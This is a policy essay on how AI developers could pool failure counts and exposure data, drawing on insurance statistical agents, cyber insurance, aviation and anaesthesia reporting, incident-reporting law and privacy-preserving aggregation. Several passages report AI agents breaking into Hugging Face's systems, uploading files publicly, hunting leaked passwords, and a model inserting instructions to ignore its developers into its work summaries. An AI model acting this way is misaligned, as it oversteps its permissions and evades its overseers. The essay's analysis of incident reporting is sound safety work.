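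Nine years before the change, Eisenach pointed out a drawback of independence. Once insurers have built their computer systems around a collector's format, leaving is expensive, so an independent collector can raise its fees or threaten to change the format. Insurers that own the collector face less of this risk. Competition between agents also reduces it, but only for insurers that can manage with the less detailed data that other agents collect.

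### Did ISO raise prices?

Critics worried that ISO helped insurers to collude. Competitors that start from the same forecast can end up with similar prices without agreeing on them, and the forecast involves judgement. In a 1982 filing for Illinois, ISO calculated that trends in claims would raise the cost of bodily injury cover by 1.3% and of property damage cover by 4.8%. It then replaced these figures with minimums of 8% and 9%, arguing that the calculated ones could be too low during inflation. Illinois already used loss costs, which leave out expenses and profit, yet ISO still had influence over prices.

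Eisenach's study for the FTC tested the charge in three ways:

- He calculated how concentrated each state's car insurance market would be if all the companies affiliated with ISO acted as one. In some states it would have been concentrated enough for joint action to harm competition.
- He compared insurers' prices with ISO's recommended ones in 40 states. Insurers followed ISO more closely in states that had to approve prices in advance, but even there, adherence wasn't widespread.
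- He compared average premiums and claims costs per insured car across states in 1980, allowing for differences in risk, income, population and regulation. Neither ISO's procedures nor the market share of its affiliates had a statistically significant effect.

He found little evidence of a cartel, and little evidence that setting prices jointly saved money beyond what insurers gained from sharing claims data. He cautioned that his measures of joint price-setting were crude.

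Eisenach thought it unlikely that he had missed a large effect, because his best model explained 93% of the variation in premiums between states. But a comparison between states can't detect an effect that is the same everywhere, such as a 5% price increase caused by ISO in every state. The study is therefore better evidence that the differences between ISO's procedures hardly mattered than that ISO had no effect on prices.

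For the same reason, the study couldn't estimate how much worse prices or forecasts would be without pooling. Every state allowed insurers to share claims data, so Eisenach had no state without sharing for comparison. Insurers' long experience does show that a pool can operate for decades.

### How much do small insurers need the pool?

ISO's defenders reply that small insurers couldn't compete without pooled data. Thompson's example is general liability insurance for businesses, which has more than 1,100 classes of customer, from hardware stores to coal mines. Few insurers have enough claims in each class to estimate what that class costs to insure. A typical insurer with $50 million of this business in 25 states paid ISO about $75,000 a year, while ISO spent more than $11 million in 2005 producing the loss costs, rules and forms.

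Taken literally, this means an insurer that reproduced all of ISO's work would spend 22% of its premiums on it. This overstates the likely cost, because a small insurer could analyse only the classes it sells or share a consultant with others. Thompson was also asking Congress to keep an exemption that benefited his company. He adds that markets are least concentrated where ISO's customers have the largest share. But small insurers are the most likely to need ISO, so a market with many of them would have many ISO customers even if ISO did nothing to help them survive.

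ISO's 1982 Illinois filing provides better evidence. ISO would rely entirely on a territory's own data only if the territory had at least 3,000 claims, and only three of the 26 territories had that many. Even the combined data of many insurers were too thin to rely on alone in most territories, so a small insurer's own data would have been nearly useless there.

This supports sharing claims and exposures, but it doesn't show that insurers needed recommended prices. Edward Rust, the president of State Farm, a large car insurer, objected that a committee advising NAIC hadn't examined whether companies could set their own prices if they received only statistics on past losses. Eisenach likewise found no good economic reason for insurers to calculate final prices together, since each knows its own expenses best. Supporters of loss costs pointed out that small insurers had survived in Illinois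 without advisory rates. Sceptics replied that those companies might be copying recommended prices from neighbouring states. ISO later withdrew advisory rates across the country, which ended that possibility. Thompson's account of small insurers relying on loss costs in 2006 suggests that they had managed without advisory rates.

An AI pool could stop at an earlier stage than ISO does, because a small developer mainly needs other developers' failure counts and exposures, and perhaps help with the statistics. It doesn't need to know what they charge or how much they spend on safety.

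### What made the system work

Insurance statistical agents got their data mainly because every licensed insurer had to report it. Companies with bad records couldn't stay out, and companies with no claims still supplied their exposures. AI developers don't need a comparable licence to sell their products, so a regulator couldn't threaten to revoke one if they refused to report.

The exposure unit was also simple. A car-month means the same thing to every insurer, and an insurer has to track how long each policy lasts in order to charge for it. AI tasks vary far more in length and difficulty, and developers don't necessarily bill by the task.

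Statistical agents could collect data without being neutral because the law required insurers to report it. Insurers controlled ISO until 1994, and an insurers' trade association still owned ISS in 2013. A voluntary pool of AI developers would probably need a neutral collector from the start, since members who distrusted the collector could leave.

More than 400 insurers reported to ISS alone, so one company's mistakes could do little damage to the national totals, and its figures were hard to pick out of them. A pool with six AI developers would have neither advantage.

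Finally, the risks changed slowly enough for old data to remain useful. When the examiners visited, ISS hadn't changed its statistical plans since 2001. The NAIC handbook warns that a new reporting requirement can take several years to produce meaningful data, and the NAIC's annual car insurance reports appear 15 months after the year they cover. A developer that releases a new model every four months would replace its model three times in those 15 months. Statistical agents also produce quarterly "Fast Track" reports within 60 to 75 days, which would suit AI better. They do this by collecting only summary figures from the largest insurers, so an AI pool that copied them would leave out the small developers it was meant to help.

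## Why would AI developers contribute instead of free-riding?

A developer that contributes to a pool spends staff time and pays legal fees, and customers or rivals might learn how often its agents fail. The data it contributes mostly benefits other developers, because the contributor already has its own record. A developer that can see the pool's results anyway is therefore tempted to free-ride by using them without contributing data.

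### A contribution game

Suppose that ten developers each decide whether to contribute a record. Contributing costs a developer $100,000, and each record is worth $20,000 to every other developer that can use the results. One contribution therefore creates up to $180,000 of benefits for the others. The table shows a developer's gain or loss in thousands of dollars.

| Others contributing | Public results: contribute | Public results: withhold | Members only: join | Members only: stay out |
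|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | −40 | 60 | −40 | 0 |
| 6 | 20 | 120 | 20 | 0 |
| 9 | 80 | 180 | 80 | 0 |

If the results are public, a developer is $100,000 better off withholding its data, whatever the others do. If all ten withhold their data, there is no pool, and each misses out on the $80,000 it would have gained if all had contributed.

When only contributors can see the results, a developer that stays out gets nothing, and a developer gains by joining if at least six others join. This doesn't guarantee that a pool will form, because the first few members lose money unless enough others follow. One solution is an agreement that takes effect only when seven developers have signed it.

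Each extra record improves the estimate less than the last. In the earlier example of a small developer with 50,000 tasks, six large contributors brought its typical error down to about 7.4 failures per million, and adding more could not bring it below 7.0. A small firm might therefore find even a pool of six worth joining, though the six would have less reason to include it.

### The developers with the most data gain the least

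The game assumes that every developer has the same amount of data. If the credibility constant is 156,000 tasks, as in the small developer's example, a firm that has completed 10 million tasks has a credibility factor of 10/10.156 = 0.98. It can already estimate its own failure rate to within about 1 per million. Joining the pool would reduce that error by less than 1%, whereas the small developer's error would fall by half.

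Yet the large firm's data are worth the most to the pool. At 10 failures per million tasks, the large firm would expect about 100 failures and the small developer 0.5 on average. The large firm's record is worth about four small ones for estimating the group mean, because the best weights are proportional to the members' credibility factors (0.98 and 0.24). It is worth about 200 small ones for finding out which situations cause failures, because every recorded failure helps with that.

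The large firm gains more from joining when failures are rarer. The table shows how much joining reduces each firm's typical error, assuming the same relative spread of failure rates as in the example.

| Group mean per million | Z, 10 million tasks | Error reduction, 10 million tasks | Error reduction, 50,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 1% | 51% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 7% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 38% | 94% |

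A pool that wants large developers to join should focus on the rarest and most serious failures, because even large developers can't measure those alone. But at 0.1 failures per million tasks, a developer with 10 million tasks would expect to contribute only one failure, so the pool would need many developers of that size.

Small members could also pay large ones for their data. Sixty firms paying $5,000 each would raise $300,000, three times the cost of contributing in the game. Whether that would be enough depends on how much a large developer expects to lose by revealing its failure rate.

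### Hidden failures do more damage than missing members

Free-riding shrinks the pool, but selective reporting biases the failure rate estimated from it. Suppose ten developers complete a million tasks each and have 100 failures in total, or 10 per million tasks. If a random half of them stay out, the pool would have about 50 failures in 5 million tasks, so the estimate would be less precise but still unbiased, at about 10 per million. If all ten join and each hides half its failures, the pool would have 50 failures in 10 million tasks, and the estimate would be 5 per million.

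Adding members doesn't help if they hide failures too. A pool with 1,000 reported failures would have a margin of error of only 6%, but its estimate would be half the true rate. The underreporting would also lower the estimate for the small developer with no failures from 7.6 to 4.3 per million, and its 95% upper bound from 19 to 11, though its agent would be no safer.

If the most dangerous developers stay out, they also bias the pooled failure rate downward. Suppose five of the ten developers fail 4 times per million tasks and the other five fail 16 times. If only the safer five join, the pool's rate is 4 per million instead of 10, the average across all ten.

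Restricting access to members gives developers a reason to join but not to report their failures honestly. In the earlier example, reporting a single failure would raise the small developer's estimated rate from 7.6 to 12.4 per million. An insurer that set premiums in proportion to the estimate would charge the developer 63% more. Hiding the failure would hardly change the group mean, so the developer would still get nearly the full benefit of the pool.

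### Why driverless car companies keep crash data to themselves

The best evidence about how developers see such data comes from driverless cars. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues held interviews in 2023 with twelve people who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes, mostly at car makers and driverless technology companies.

All the interviewees saw benefits in sharing. One pointed out that it was wasteful for so many companies' cars to drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. Earlier research had often blamed privacy rules for the lack of sharing, but most of the interviewees' companies already blurred faces, and Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may be little more than an excuse.

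The interviewees worried more about what their data would reveal:

- how the company defines a dangerous event
- how it builds and trains its models
- where its vehicles tend to fail
- who might be legally liable

Interviewees also considered the data expensive to produce. One company had a department of 600 to 700 people labelling it. Another interviewee called data "the new gold", because the first company to solve a problem with it would be the first to reach the market.

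The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through their own contacts, so it may overrepresent people willing to discuss company secrets. The interviews were also about detailed recordings, such as video and sensor data, rather than counts. Counts reveal much less, so they should be easier to obtain than recordings. But two of the four worries would remain, because counts could still show where the product fails, especially if the pool divides failures into narrow categories, and they could interest a lawyer.

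Sandhaus and colleagues criticise American and European rules for requiring companies to report only basic facts about crashes, and find that companies share little more than that. Basic facts are enough to estimate rates as long as they include exposure, such as miles driven. California requires companies to report mileage, which has made it possible to calculate crash rates there even though companies keep their recordings secret.

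Several interviewees were more willing to share data with universities than with competitors, because sharing with universities could improve their reputation at less risk. Some also favoured methods that let companies train a shared model without handing over their data.

### How cyber insurers came to share data

Insurers have also kept data from one another when a market was new. Trout and colleagues describe how cyber insurers, who cover losses from hacking and data breaches, treated their claims records as a competitive advantage. An insurer that can price a risk nobody else understands can earn unusually high profits, so it has little reason to share its data with rivals. American antitrust law lets insurers pool claims data, so it wasn't the obstacle.

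In the 2010s governments began to require companies in critical industries to report cyber incidents, and gave legal protection to those that shared information about threats. In 2021, after years of keeping separate records, several major insurers formed CyberAcuView. It combines their data and shares the analysis only with members, so other insurers can't free-ride on it.

Trout and colleagues partly blame the delay for the weakness of the cyber insurance market, citing estimates that insurance covers only 1% to 10% of losses from cyber incidents. But cyber insurers also failed to agree on standard policy wording and minimum security measures, so it's impossible to tell how much of the shortfall came from a lack of shared data.

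They expect AI insurers to have less reason to hoard data, because AI changes so fast that old records lose their value within months. They also consider AI failure rates less sensitive than cyber data, which could help attackers or expose personal information. The argument about sensitivity is convincing for simple counts. The argument about hoarding is weaker, because pooled records would go out of date just as fast, and a lead of a few months could be worth a lot in such a fast-growing market. Trout also works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from a shared database.

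### What worked in aviation and anaesthesia

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System gets its reports by reducing the risk to people who report. NASA removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does have that power, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. A pilot who fears being caught is therefore better off filing a report than staying silent.

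The separation between NASA and the FAA matters because people who fear a fine won't volunteer information. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that, for this reason, few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The FAA itself runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers.

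People can learn from the reports pilots submit to NASA's system, but they can't use them to calculate how often problems occur, because nobody knows what share of problems pilots report. That share can rise simply because pilots become more worried about penalties.

Aviation analysts can estimate incident rates when they know what share of incidents is reported. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, drawing on one main system and at least ten others. With that figure, an analyst could infer about 1,000 collisions from 910 reports and divide by the number of flights. AI developers would need similar estimates of the share of failures they miss.

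The Closed Claims Project used records that insurers already had, so no doctor had to volunteer a mistake. Malpractice premiums for anaesthesiologists rose sharply in the 1970s, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists responded by working with insurers to study their files on past claims. Because the claims were closed, sharing the files put no pending case at risk. Insurers could expect fewer claims in return, and Trout and colleagues report that doctors who adopted the resulting practices got premium reductions of 15% to 25%.

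Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues write that experts widely regard the project as a major cause, although monitoring equipment and drugs also improved over those decades. These rates can't have come from the project's files, which don't record how many patients had an anaesthetic without making a claim. In the files, death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%, but that share would also have fallen if patients had made more claims for minor injuries.

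AI insurers could copy the approach by studying their own closed claims. They would face a long delay, since a lawsuit can take years and a model may be obsolete in months. To calculate failure rates, they would also have to ask each customer how many tasks its agents had completed.

### What AI developers already share with each other

The nearest thing to a pool among AI developers is an agreement between the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how its member firms signed the agreement in March 2025. Six companies have taken part so far: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information:

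- vulnerabilities, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- worrying capabilities, such as an ability to help develop biological weapons

Members may use what they learn for only nine purposes, all related to safety and security, including testing models, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents and doing safety research. Estimating a failure rate could count as research or testing, but setting an insurance price isn't one of the nine. The three categories also don't include exposure, so the agreement doesn't give members the data they need to calculate rates.

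According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and have used them to improve their models. The Forum is describing its own work, but the claim is plausible because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's. Even the largest developer therefore learns something it couldn't have worked out from its own data, whereas it gets much less from the group's mean failure rate.

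Smaller developers don't take part. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that build the most advanced models. Firms that build products on those models, such as invoice agents, would presumably have to wait longer.

### What the law requires

No general US law requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. State laws also require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. An agent that misbehaves in a test may trigger neither duty.

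California, New York and Illinois have gone further by passing laws on advanced AI that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, came first and influenced the others. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026).

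In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. California officials said the breach didn't meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the events that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. If such a serious breach falls below the threshold, the state will receive reports of hardly any of the events that a pool would count.

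OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities. Trout and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models and of systems with high-risk uses to report serious incidents, but that much of this information will be available only to regulators. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy institute GovAI, adds that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another. Other developers therefore can't count on learning anything from a report to EU authorities.

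New York's RAISE Act applies to developers of models that take a lot of money and computing power to train. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that these criteria are a weak indicator of how dangerous an agent is, which also depends on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. Matias and Zhang recommend collecting reports from everyone in the supply chain, since developers of open-weight models often can't see incidents. They also warn that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

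### Voluntary reporting since the Hugging Face breach

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA is voluntary. According to Hoefer, it covers near misses as well as incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Under the guidance, developers of any size can report to the agencies, and they should keep tamper-evident logs and analyse what went wrong before restarting the system.

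A White House task force said that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it has since put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process. Reporting could therefore become less voluntary, at least for the companies the task force focuses on.

OpenAI has set itself deadlines of six business days to disclose simple cases and twelve to disclose those that need a minor investigation, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, will take longer. Any employee can flag a case, and those who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior managers.

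The six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 show why incident reports alone don't give a failure rate. Some involved agents that uploaded files to public websites or looked for leaked passwords to online services. In another, an unreleased model put instructions to ignore its developers in summaries of its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries, which would be a high rate out of 1,000 summaries but a low one out of 10 million.

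Voluntary disclosure can also make an honest company look worse than a silent one. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This disadvantage may be the reason, since a legal duty to disclose adds little work for a company that already publishes its incidents and makes its competitors publish theirs too. Public pressure after the hack could explain the request just as well.

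| Arrangement | What developers share | Exposure? | Smaller developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | No | Not yet |
| California's SB 53 | The most serious incidents | No | Few, since it covers only the most advanced models |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | No | Some, if their systems have high-risk uses |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incidents involving the most expensive models | No | Few |
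| US federal guidance | Incidents and near misses in training and tests | No | Yes, if they choose to |
| OpenAI's own policy | Misbehaviour that OpenAI chooses to publish | No | No |

All the legal duties begin with an incident, so none of them would collect the exposure of developers that had no failures.

### Changing the incentives

The numbers in the contribution game can illustrate how possible remedies could work, such as legal protection that cuts the cost of contributing to $40,000, a $120,000 insurance discount for contributors, or a $150,000 fine for not contributing.

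| Remedy | Worth contributing if results are public? | Other members needed if results are members-only |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 6 |
| Legal protection | No | 3 |
| Insurance discount | Yes | 0 |
| Fine | Yes | 0 |

The pool could encourage developers to join by sharing its results only with members. This needs no new law, and both CyberAcuView and the Frontier Model Forum do it. Its main weakness is that it keeps safety information from others who could use it, including customers, researchers and developers that can't afford to join. The pool could publish a rough average and give only members the details, but every published figure reduces the reward for joining. Results could also leak, since insurers and customers would want to see them.

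Trout and colleagues conclude that some legal compulsion is probably necessary, because developers won't be persuaded to share near misses that could damage their reputation. Insurance pools also rely on compulsion, since every licensed insurer has to report. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) points to American health care, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. It recommends combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

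GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum disagree about how much reporting to require. GovAI wants mandatory reports to include near misses and events during training, testing and internal use. The Forum argues, in effect, that near misses belong in voluntary channels because broad duties would overwhelm regulators with unimportant reports and make companies more cautious about what they share. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to comply, but its concern is reasonable if each near miss needs its own report. The concern is much weaker if companies file a quarterly report with a few totals, such as 40 near misses and 2 incidents in 3 million tasks. That report would also provide the missing exposure data, which here is the number of tasks.

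Companies have a financial reason to obey a mandate only if breaking it costs more than complying. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. Its disclosure rules on risk assessment apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even for the smallest of these, the maximum fine per violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company could easily lose more than that if customers learned about an embarrassing failure.

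A safe harbour is a rule that protects companies from some penalties if they report promptly and honestly. GovAI recommends testing the idea, and it has worked in aviation. Critics can reasonably object that it lets companies escape responsibility for harm, which is why the FAA's protection excludes accidents and deliberate violations. A safe harbour also can't stop customers from choosing a rival with a lower failure rate.

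Audits are the main remedy for hidden failures, but checking tasks at random would rarely find them. If a developer has hidden 50 failures among 10 million tasks, an auditor who examines 10,000 tasks has only a 5% chance of finding one. Auditors would do better to start with failures known from other sources, such as customer complaints, refunds and insurance claims, and check whether the developer reported them. If the developer has hidden half its failures at random, the chance that its report includes all ten of a sample of ten known failures is less than 1 in 1,000. A developer could evade this check by reporting the failures customers had noticed and hiding the rest, so auditors would also need access to internal alerts.

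Because audits miss some hidden failures, the penalty for hiding them must be larger than the savings. If hiding failures saves a developer $50,000 and an audit has a 10% chance of finding them, the penalty has to exceed $500,000. Expulsion from the pool might be enough to deter a small firm whose insurer required membership, but a large developer would lose little by being expelled.

**Requirements by insurers and customers.** An insurer can make contributing worthwhile, even if the results are public, by offering contributors a discount. The 15% to 25% discounts in anaesthesia are a useful guide. With a 20% discount, a developer that pays $600,000 a year for insurance would save $120,000, which is more than contributing costs in the game. Large customers such as banks could buy only from developers that report to a pool.

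Pressure from insurers and banks to contribute would work best on small developers, which need insurance and can't easily turn down a bank. The largest developers can pay for ordinary losses themselves and may have customers with few alternatives. Insurers might also keep the data to themselves, as cyber insurers did. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers avoid lawsuits by hiding damaging information.

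Nuclear power shows what might persuade large companies to contribute. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators realised how much of the damage from an accident they would have to pay for themselves. They created an institute that inspects plants and pools incident data, and an insurer owned by its customers supported the institute by charging lower premiums for good performance. Because operators shared the cost of one another's accidents through the insurer, each had a reason to care about the others' safety. AI developers that insured one another against their worst failures would have the same reason, and a firm with 10 million tasks could then gain much more from the pool than a 1% improvement in its own estimate.

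## Can AI developers pool data without exposing themselves?

AI developers can add up their failure counts without showing their individual counts to one another, or even to whoever runs the pool. But the totals can still reveal a member's record, especially if the pool is small or failures are rare. Keeping figures secret from competitors also does little to protect a developer in a lawsuit.

### How a total can give away its parts

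Suppose two developers form a pool and learn that together they had 12 failures in 5 million tasks. If one of them had 4 failures in 2 million tasks, it can subtract its own figures and find that the other had 8 in 3 million.

Adding members makes it harder to infer one developer's failure rate from the pooled total, unless one member is much larger than the rest. Suppose six developers have 100 failures in 20 million tasks, and nobody believes any of them fails more than 20 times per million tasks. If the largest completed 18 million tasks, the other five had at most 40 failures in their 2 million, so the largest had between 60 and 100, or 3.3 to 5.6 per million. If it completed only 8 million, its rate could be anywhere from 0 to 12.5 per million.

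A pool can also expose a member by publishing two totals that differ only by that member's data. Suppose a pool of six developers publishes a total of 100 failures, and a total of 91 for the developers that don't make payment agents. If only one member makes payment agents, anyone who knows this can work out that it had 9 failures.

When failures are rare, the pooled total can also reveal what individual members reported. If the total is zero, everybody knows that each member reported zero. If the total is one, the member that reported the failure knows that the others reported none.

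### Minimum numbers and maximum shares

The usual precaution is to require a minimum number of contributors and limit the share that any of them can have. Two American antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FTC, once set such limits in guidelines for health care. As Hunton Andrews Kurth's *DOJ Withdraws Policy Statements Including Guidance on Information Sharing Among Competitors* explains, the agencies generally promised not to challenge an exchange of information that met these conditions:

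- A third party, such as a trade association, managed the exchange.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five participants supplied data for each statistic.
- No participant had more than 25% of the weight in any statistic.
- No participant could work out another's data from the results.

The DOJ withdrew the guidelines on 3 February 2023 (Proskauer's *DOJ Withdraws Three Decades of Health Care Antitrust Policy*, 2023). The FTC followed on 14 July (Hogan Lovells' *FTC joins DOJ in rescinding health care antitrust policies*), calling much of the guidance outdated and saying it would judge conduct case by case. Meeting the conditions therefore no longer guarantees legal safety, but doing so is still a sensible way to limit what members can learn about each other.

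A few large developers could easily exceed the 25% limit. The pool could give them less weight. Suppose one developer has completed 10 million tasks and five others have completed 500,000 each, so the largest has 80% of the tasks. If the credibility constant is 156,000 tasks and the pool weights each member's failure rate by its credibility factor, the largest has only about 21% of the weight. These weights are also better for estimating the group mean.

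The three-month rule would be a bigger drawback. Data for January to March couldn't appear until July. By then, the average task would be about four and a half months old, and many developers would have replaced the model the data came from.

### Four sums are enough

Members of a pool can use credibility weighting without revealing their individual records. For Poisson counts, the Bühlmann–Straub method needs only the number of members and four sums. The table shows how to calculate these sums for the three vehicle fleets in the earlier example, with exposure in millions of kilometres.

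| Sum | Fleets A, B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|
| T: exposures | 10 + 5 + 5 | 20 |
| N: failures (crashes) | 10 + 10 + 2 | 22 |
| Q: squared exposures | 100 + 25 + 25 | 150 |
| R: squared failures divided by exposure | 100/10 + 100/5 + 4/5 | 30.8 |

The group mean is N/T = 1.1 crashes per million km. Multiplying out the squares in the earlier formula for S, the observed spread, gives

S = R − N²/T = 30.8 − 24.2 = 6.6

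This is the same value as before, so K is again 3.125 million km. Each fleet can then privately calculate its own Z and its own estimate, so Fleet C doesn't have to tell anyone that it had two crashes.

If failures come in clusters, the pool also needs a fifth sum, which adds up how much each member's own rate varied between quarters.

However, four sums reveal much more than a single total. Fleet A can subtract its own record from each sum, which leaves 10 million km, 12 crashes, squared exposures that sum to 50 and an R of 20.8 for the other two fleets. Only exposures of 5 million km each and crash counts of 10 and 2 fit these figures. Fleet A has therefore recovered both competitors' records exactly, although it doesn't know which of them had 10 crashes.

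In a pool of six, each member would have to work out ten unknown figures from four equations, so many combinations fit. But the pooled results can still identify a member if failures are rare. Suppose the six had only one failure between them. R is then 1 divided by the exposure of the developer that had it. If exposure is measured in millions of tasks and R is 0.5, that developer completed 2 million tasks. Anyone who knows roughly how many tasks each member completes could probably identify that developer.

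### How to add up hidden numbers

Secure aggregation calculates a sum without revealing the numbers in it. In a simple version, each pair of members privately agrees on a random number, called a mask. One member adds the mask to its figure and the other subtracts it from its own. The masks cancel out when the collector adds everything up.

Suppose A and B agree on 731, A and C on 258, and B and C on 604. All numbers wrap around at 1,000, so −117 becomes 883.

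| Fleet | Crashes | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | + 731 + 258 | 999 |
| B | 10 | − 731 + 604 | 883 |
| C | 2 | − 258 − 604 | 140 |

The numbers sent add up to 2,022, which wraps around to 22, the correct total. The collector learns nothing else, because fleet B would have been just as likely to send 883 with no crashes. The fleets can repeat the procedure for the other sums, using a much larger range and rounding fractions, for example to thousandths.

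If a member drops out after agreeing on its masks, the masks don't cancel and the total is meaningless. In 2017, researchers at Google published a well-known solution in which members hold pieces of each other's keys, so the remaining members can remove the missing one's masks. Employers in Boston have used a similar technique to measure the pay gap between men and women without showing anyone their payrolls.

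Secure aggregation hides the figures from the collector, but it doesn't stop members from drawing conclusions from the totals, as fleet A did. More general forms of secure computation can carry out the whole calculation and reveal only the group mean and K. The extra computing hardly matters for a few dozen members, but the software is more complicated and harder for them to check.

**False entries.** If fleet B accidentally enters its exposure in kilometres instead of millions of kilometres, the total jumps from 20 to about 5 million. The error is obvious, but nobody can tell which fleet made it. If fleet B reports 8 crashes instead of 10, nobody will notice. An insurance statistical agent would compare a suspicious submission with the insurer's accounts, but a collector that sees only masked numbers can't.

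Cryptography can solve part of this problem. A member can prove that its exposure lies within an agreed range, and that its entry for squared exposure is the correct square, without revealing either figure. It can also submit a "commitment", a sealed version of its figures that it can't change later. A visiting auditor can then check the commitment against the developer's logs. But these proofs can't show that the developer counted its failures honestly.

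The sums don't show why agents failed, so they can't help an engineer prevent the next failure. Members also have to decide in advance which sums to calculate. Adjusting failure rates for test scores, type of work and permissions would take about 15 sums instead of four, and each extra sum reveals a little more about the members. If an analyst later thinks of a better adjustment, every member has to submit data again.

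### How much noise does privacy need?

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from published results by adding random noise to them. The strength of the protection depends on a number, epsilon (ε). If a pool protects single incidents, adding or removing one incident can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1 this factor is about 2.7, so a journalist who thought there was a 50% chance that a developer had an undisclosed incident could be at most 73% sure after seeing the result.

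The standard method for a count draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). One more incident shifts the distribution of the noisy count by one, which changes the density at any point by at most a factor of e^ε, as required. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, or about 1.4 failures at ε = 1.

That much noise is tolerable for a count of 200, which already varies by about 14 through chance, but it would ruin a count of 3. The noise stays within 3 failures about 95% of the time, so if the published count is 3, the true count could easily be anything from 0 to 6.

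Hiding a developer's whole contribution takes far more noise, because removing the developer can change the total by many failures. The pool has to set in advance the maximum number of failures it will count per developer and increase the noise in proportion to that maximum.

| What the pool hides (ε = 1) | Noise, in failures | Relative to 200 failures | Relative to 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
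| One incident | 1.4 | 0.7% | 47% |
| A developer with up to 10 failures | 14 | 7% | 470% |
| A developer with up to 100 failures | 141 | 71% | 4,700% |

A low maximum reduces the noise, but the pool then leaves out any failures above it, which makes the total too low. Large developers are again the main difficulty. If 600 small developers complete 50,000 tasks each and fail 10 times per million tasks, the expected total is 300 failures. With a maximum of 5 failures each, the noise would be about 7 failures, or 2.4% of the total. With 60 such developers, the same noise would be 24% of the total.

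Noise is even more damaging to the estimate of how much members differ. One more crash for fleet B would raise R from 30.8 to 35.0, so hiding a single crash requires noise of at least 5.9 in R. The observed spread exceeds what luck would produce by only 4.4, so the noise could easily hide the real differences between the fleets, which would make K useless. Publishing both N and R with the same overall protection would require twice as much noise in each.

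Differential privacy is therefore a poor choice for a small pool of rare failures. It protects single incidents but makes the results much less accurate, and it barely hides a member's overall record. In the pool of two developers, noise of 1.4 would keep one developer from telling whether the other had 8 failures or 9, but not whether it had 8 or 80.

### Lawsuits, investigations and public records

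In American lawsuits, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. Suppose an invoice agent makes an unauthorised payment and the customer sues the developer. The customer's lawyers could demand the reports the developer had submitted to the pool, and use earlier reports of similar payments to argue that the developer knew about the danger. Secure aggregation wouldn't prevent this, because the developer still has its own figures and the logs behind them.

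Joining the pool adds only a little to this risk, since the lawyers could demand the logs anyway, but it does let them compare the developer with the rest of the group. In the earlier example, a small developer with two failures in 50,000 tasks had an estimated rate of 17 per million, compared with a group mean of 10. A plaintiff could present this as evidence that the developer knew its agent was worse than average. A developer with a low rate could use the comparison in its own defence.

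Plaintiffs and regulators can also demand records from the collector. If it holds every member's figures, one successful demand could expose them all. With secure aggregation, the collector has only totals and masked numbers to hand over.

Congress could reduce the risk by making reports to a pool privileged, so that plaintiffs generally can't obtain them or use them in court. It did this for health care in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which covers reports that hospitals send to approved safety organisations. The original medical records aren't privileged, so injured patients can still use them to prove their cases. A similar law for AI could protect a developer's quarterly report and its comparison with the group, but not its logs.

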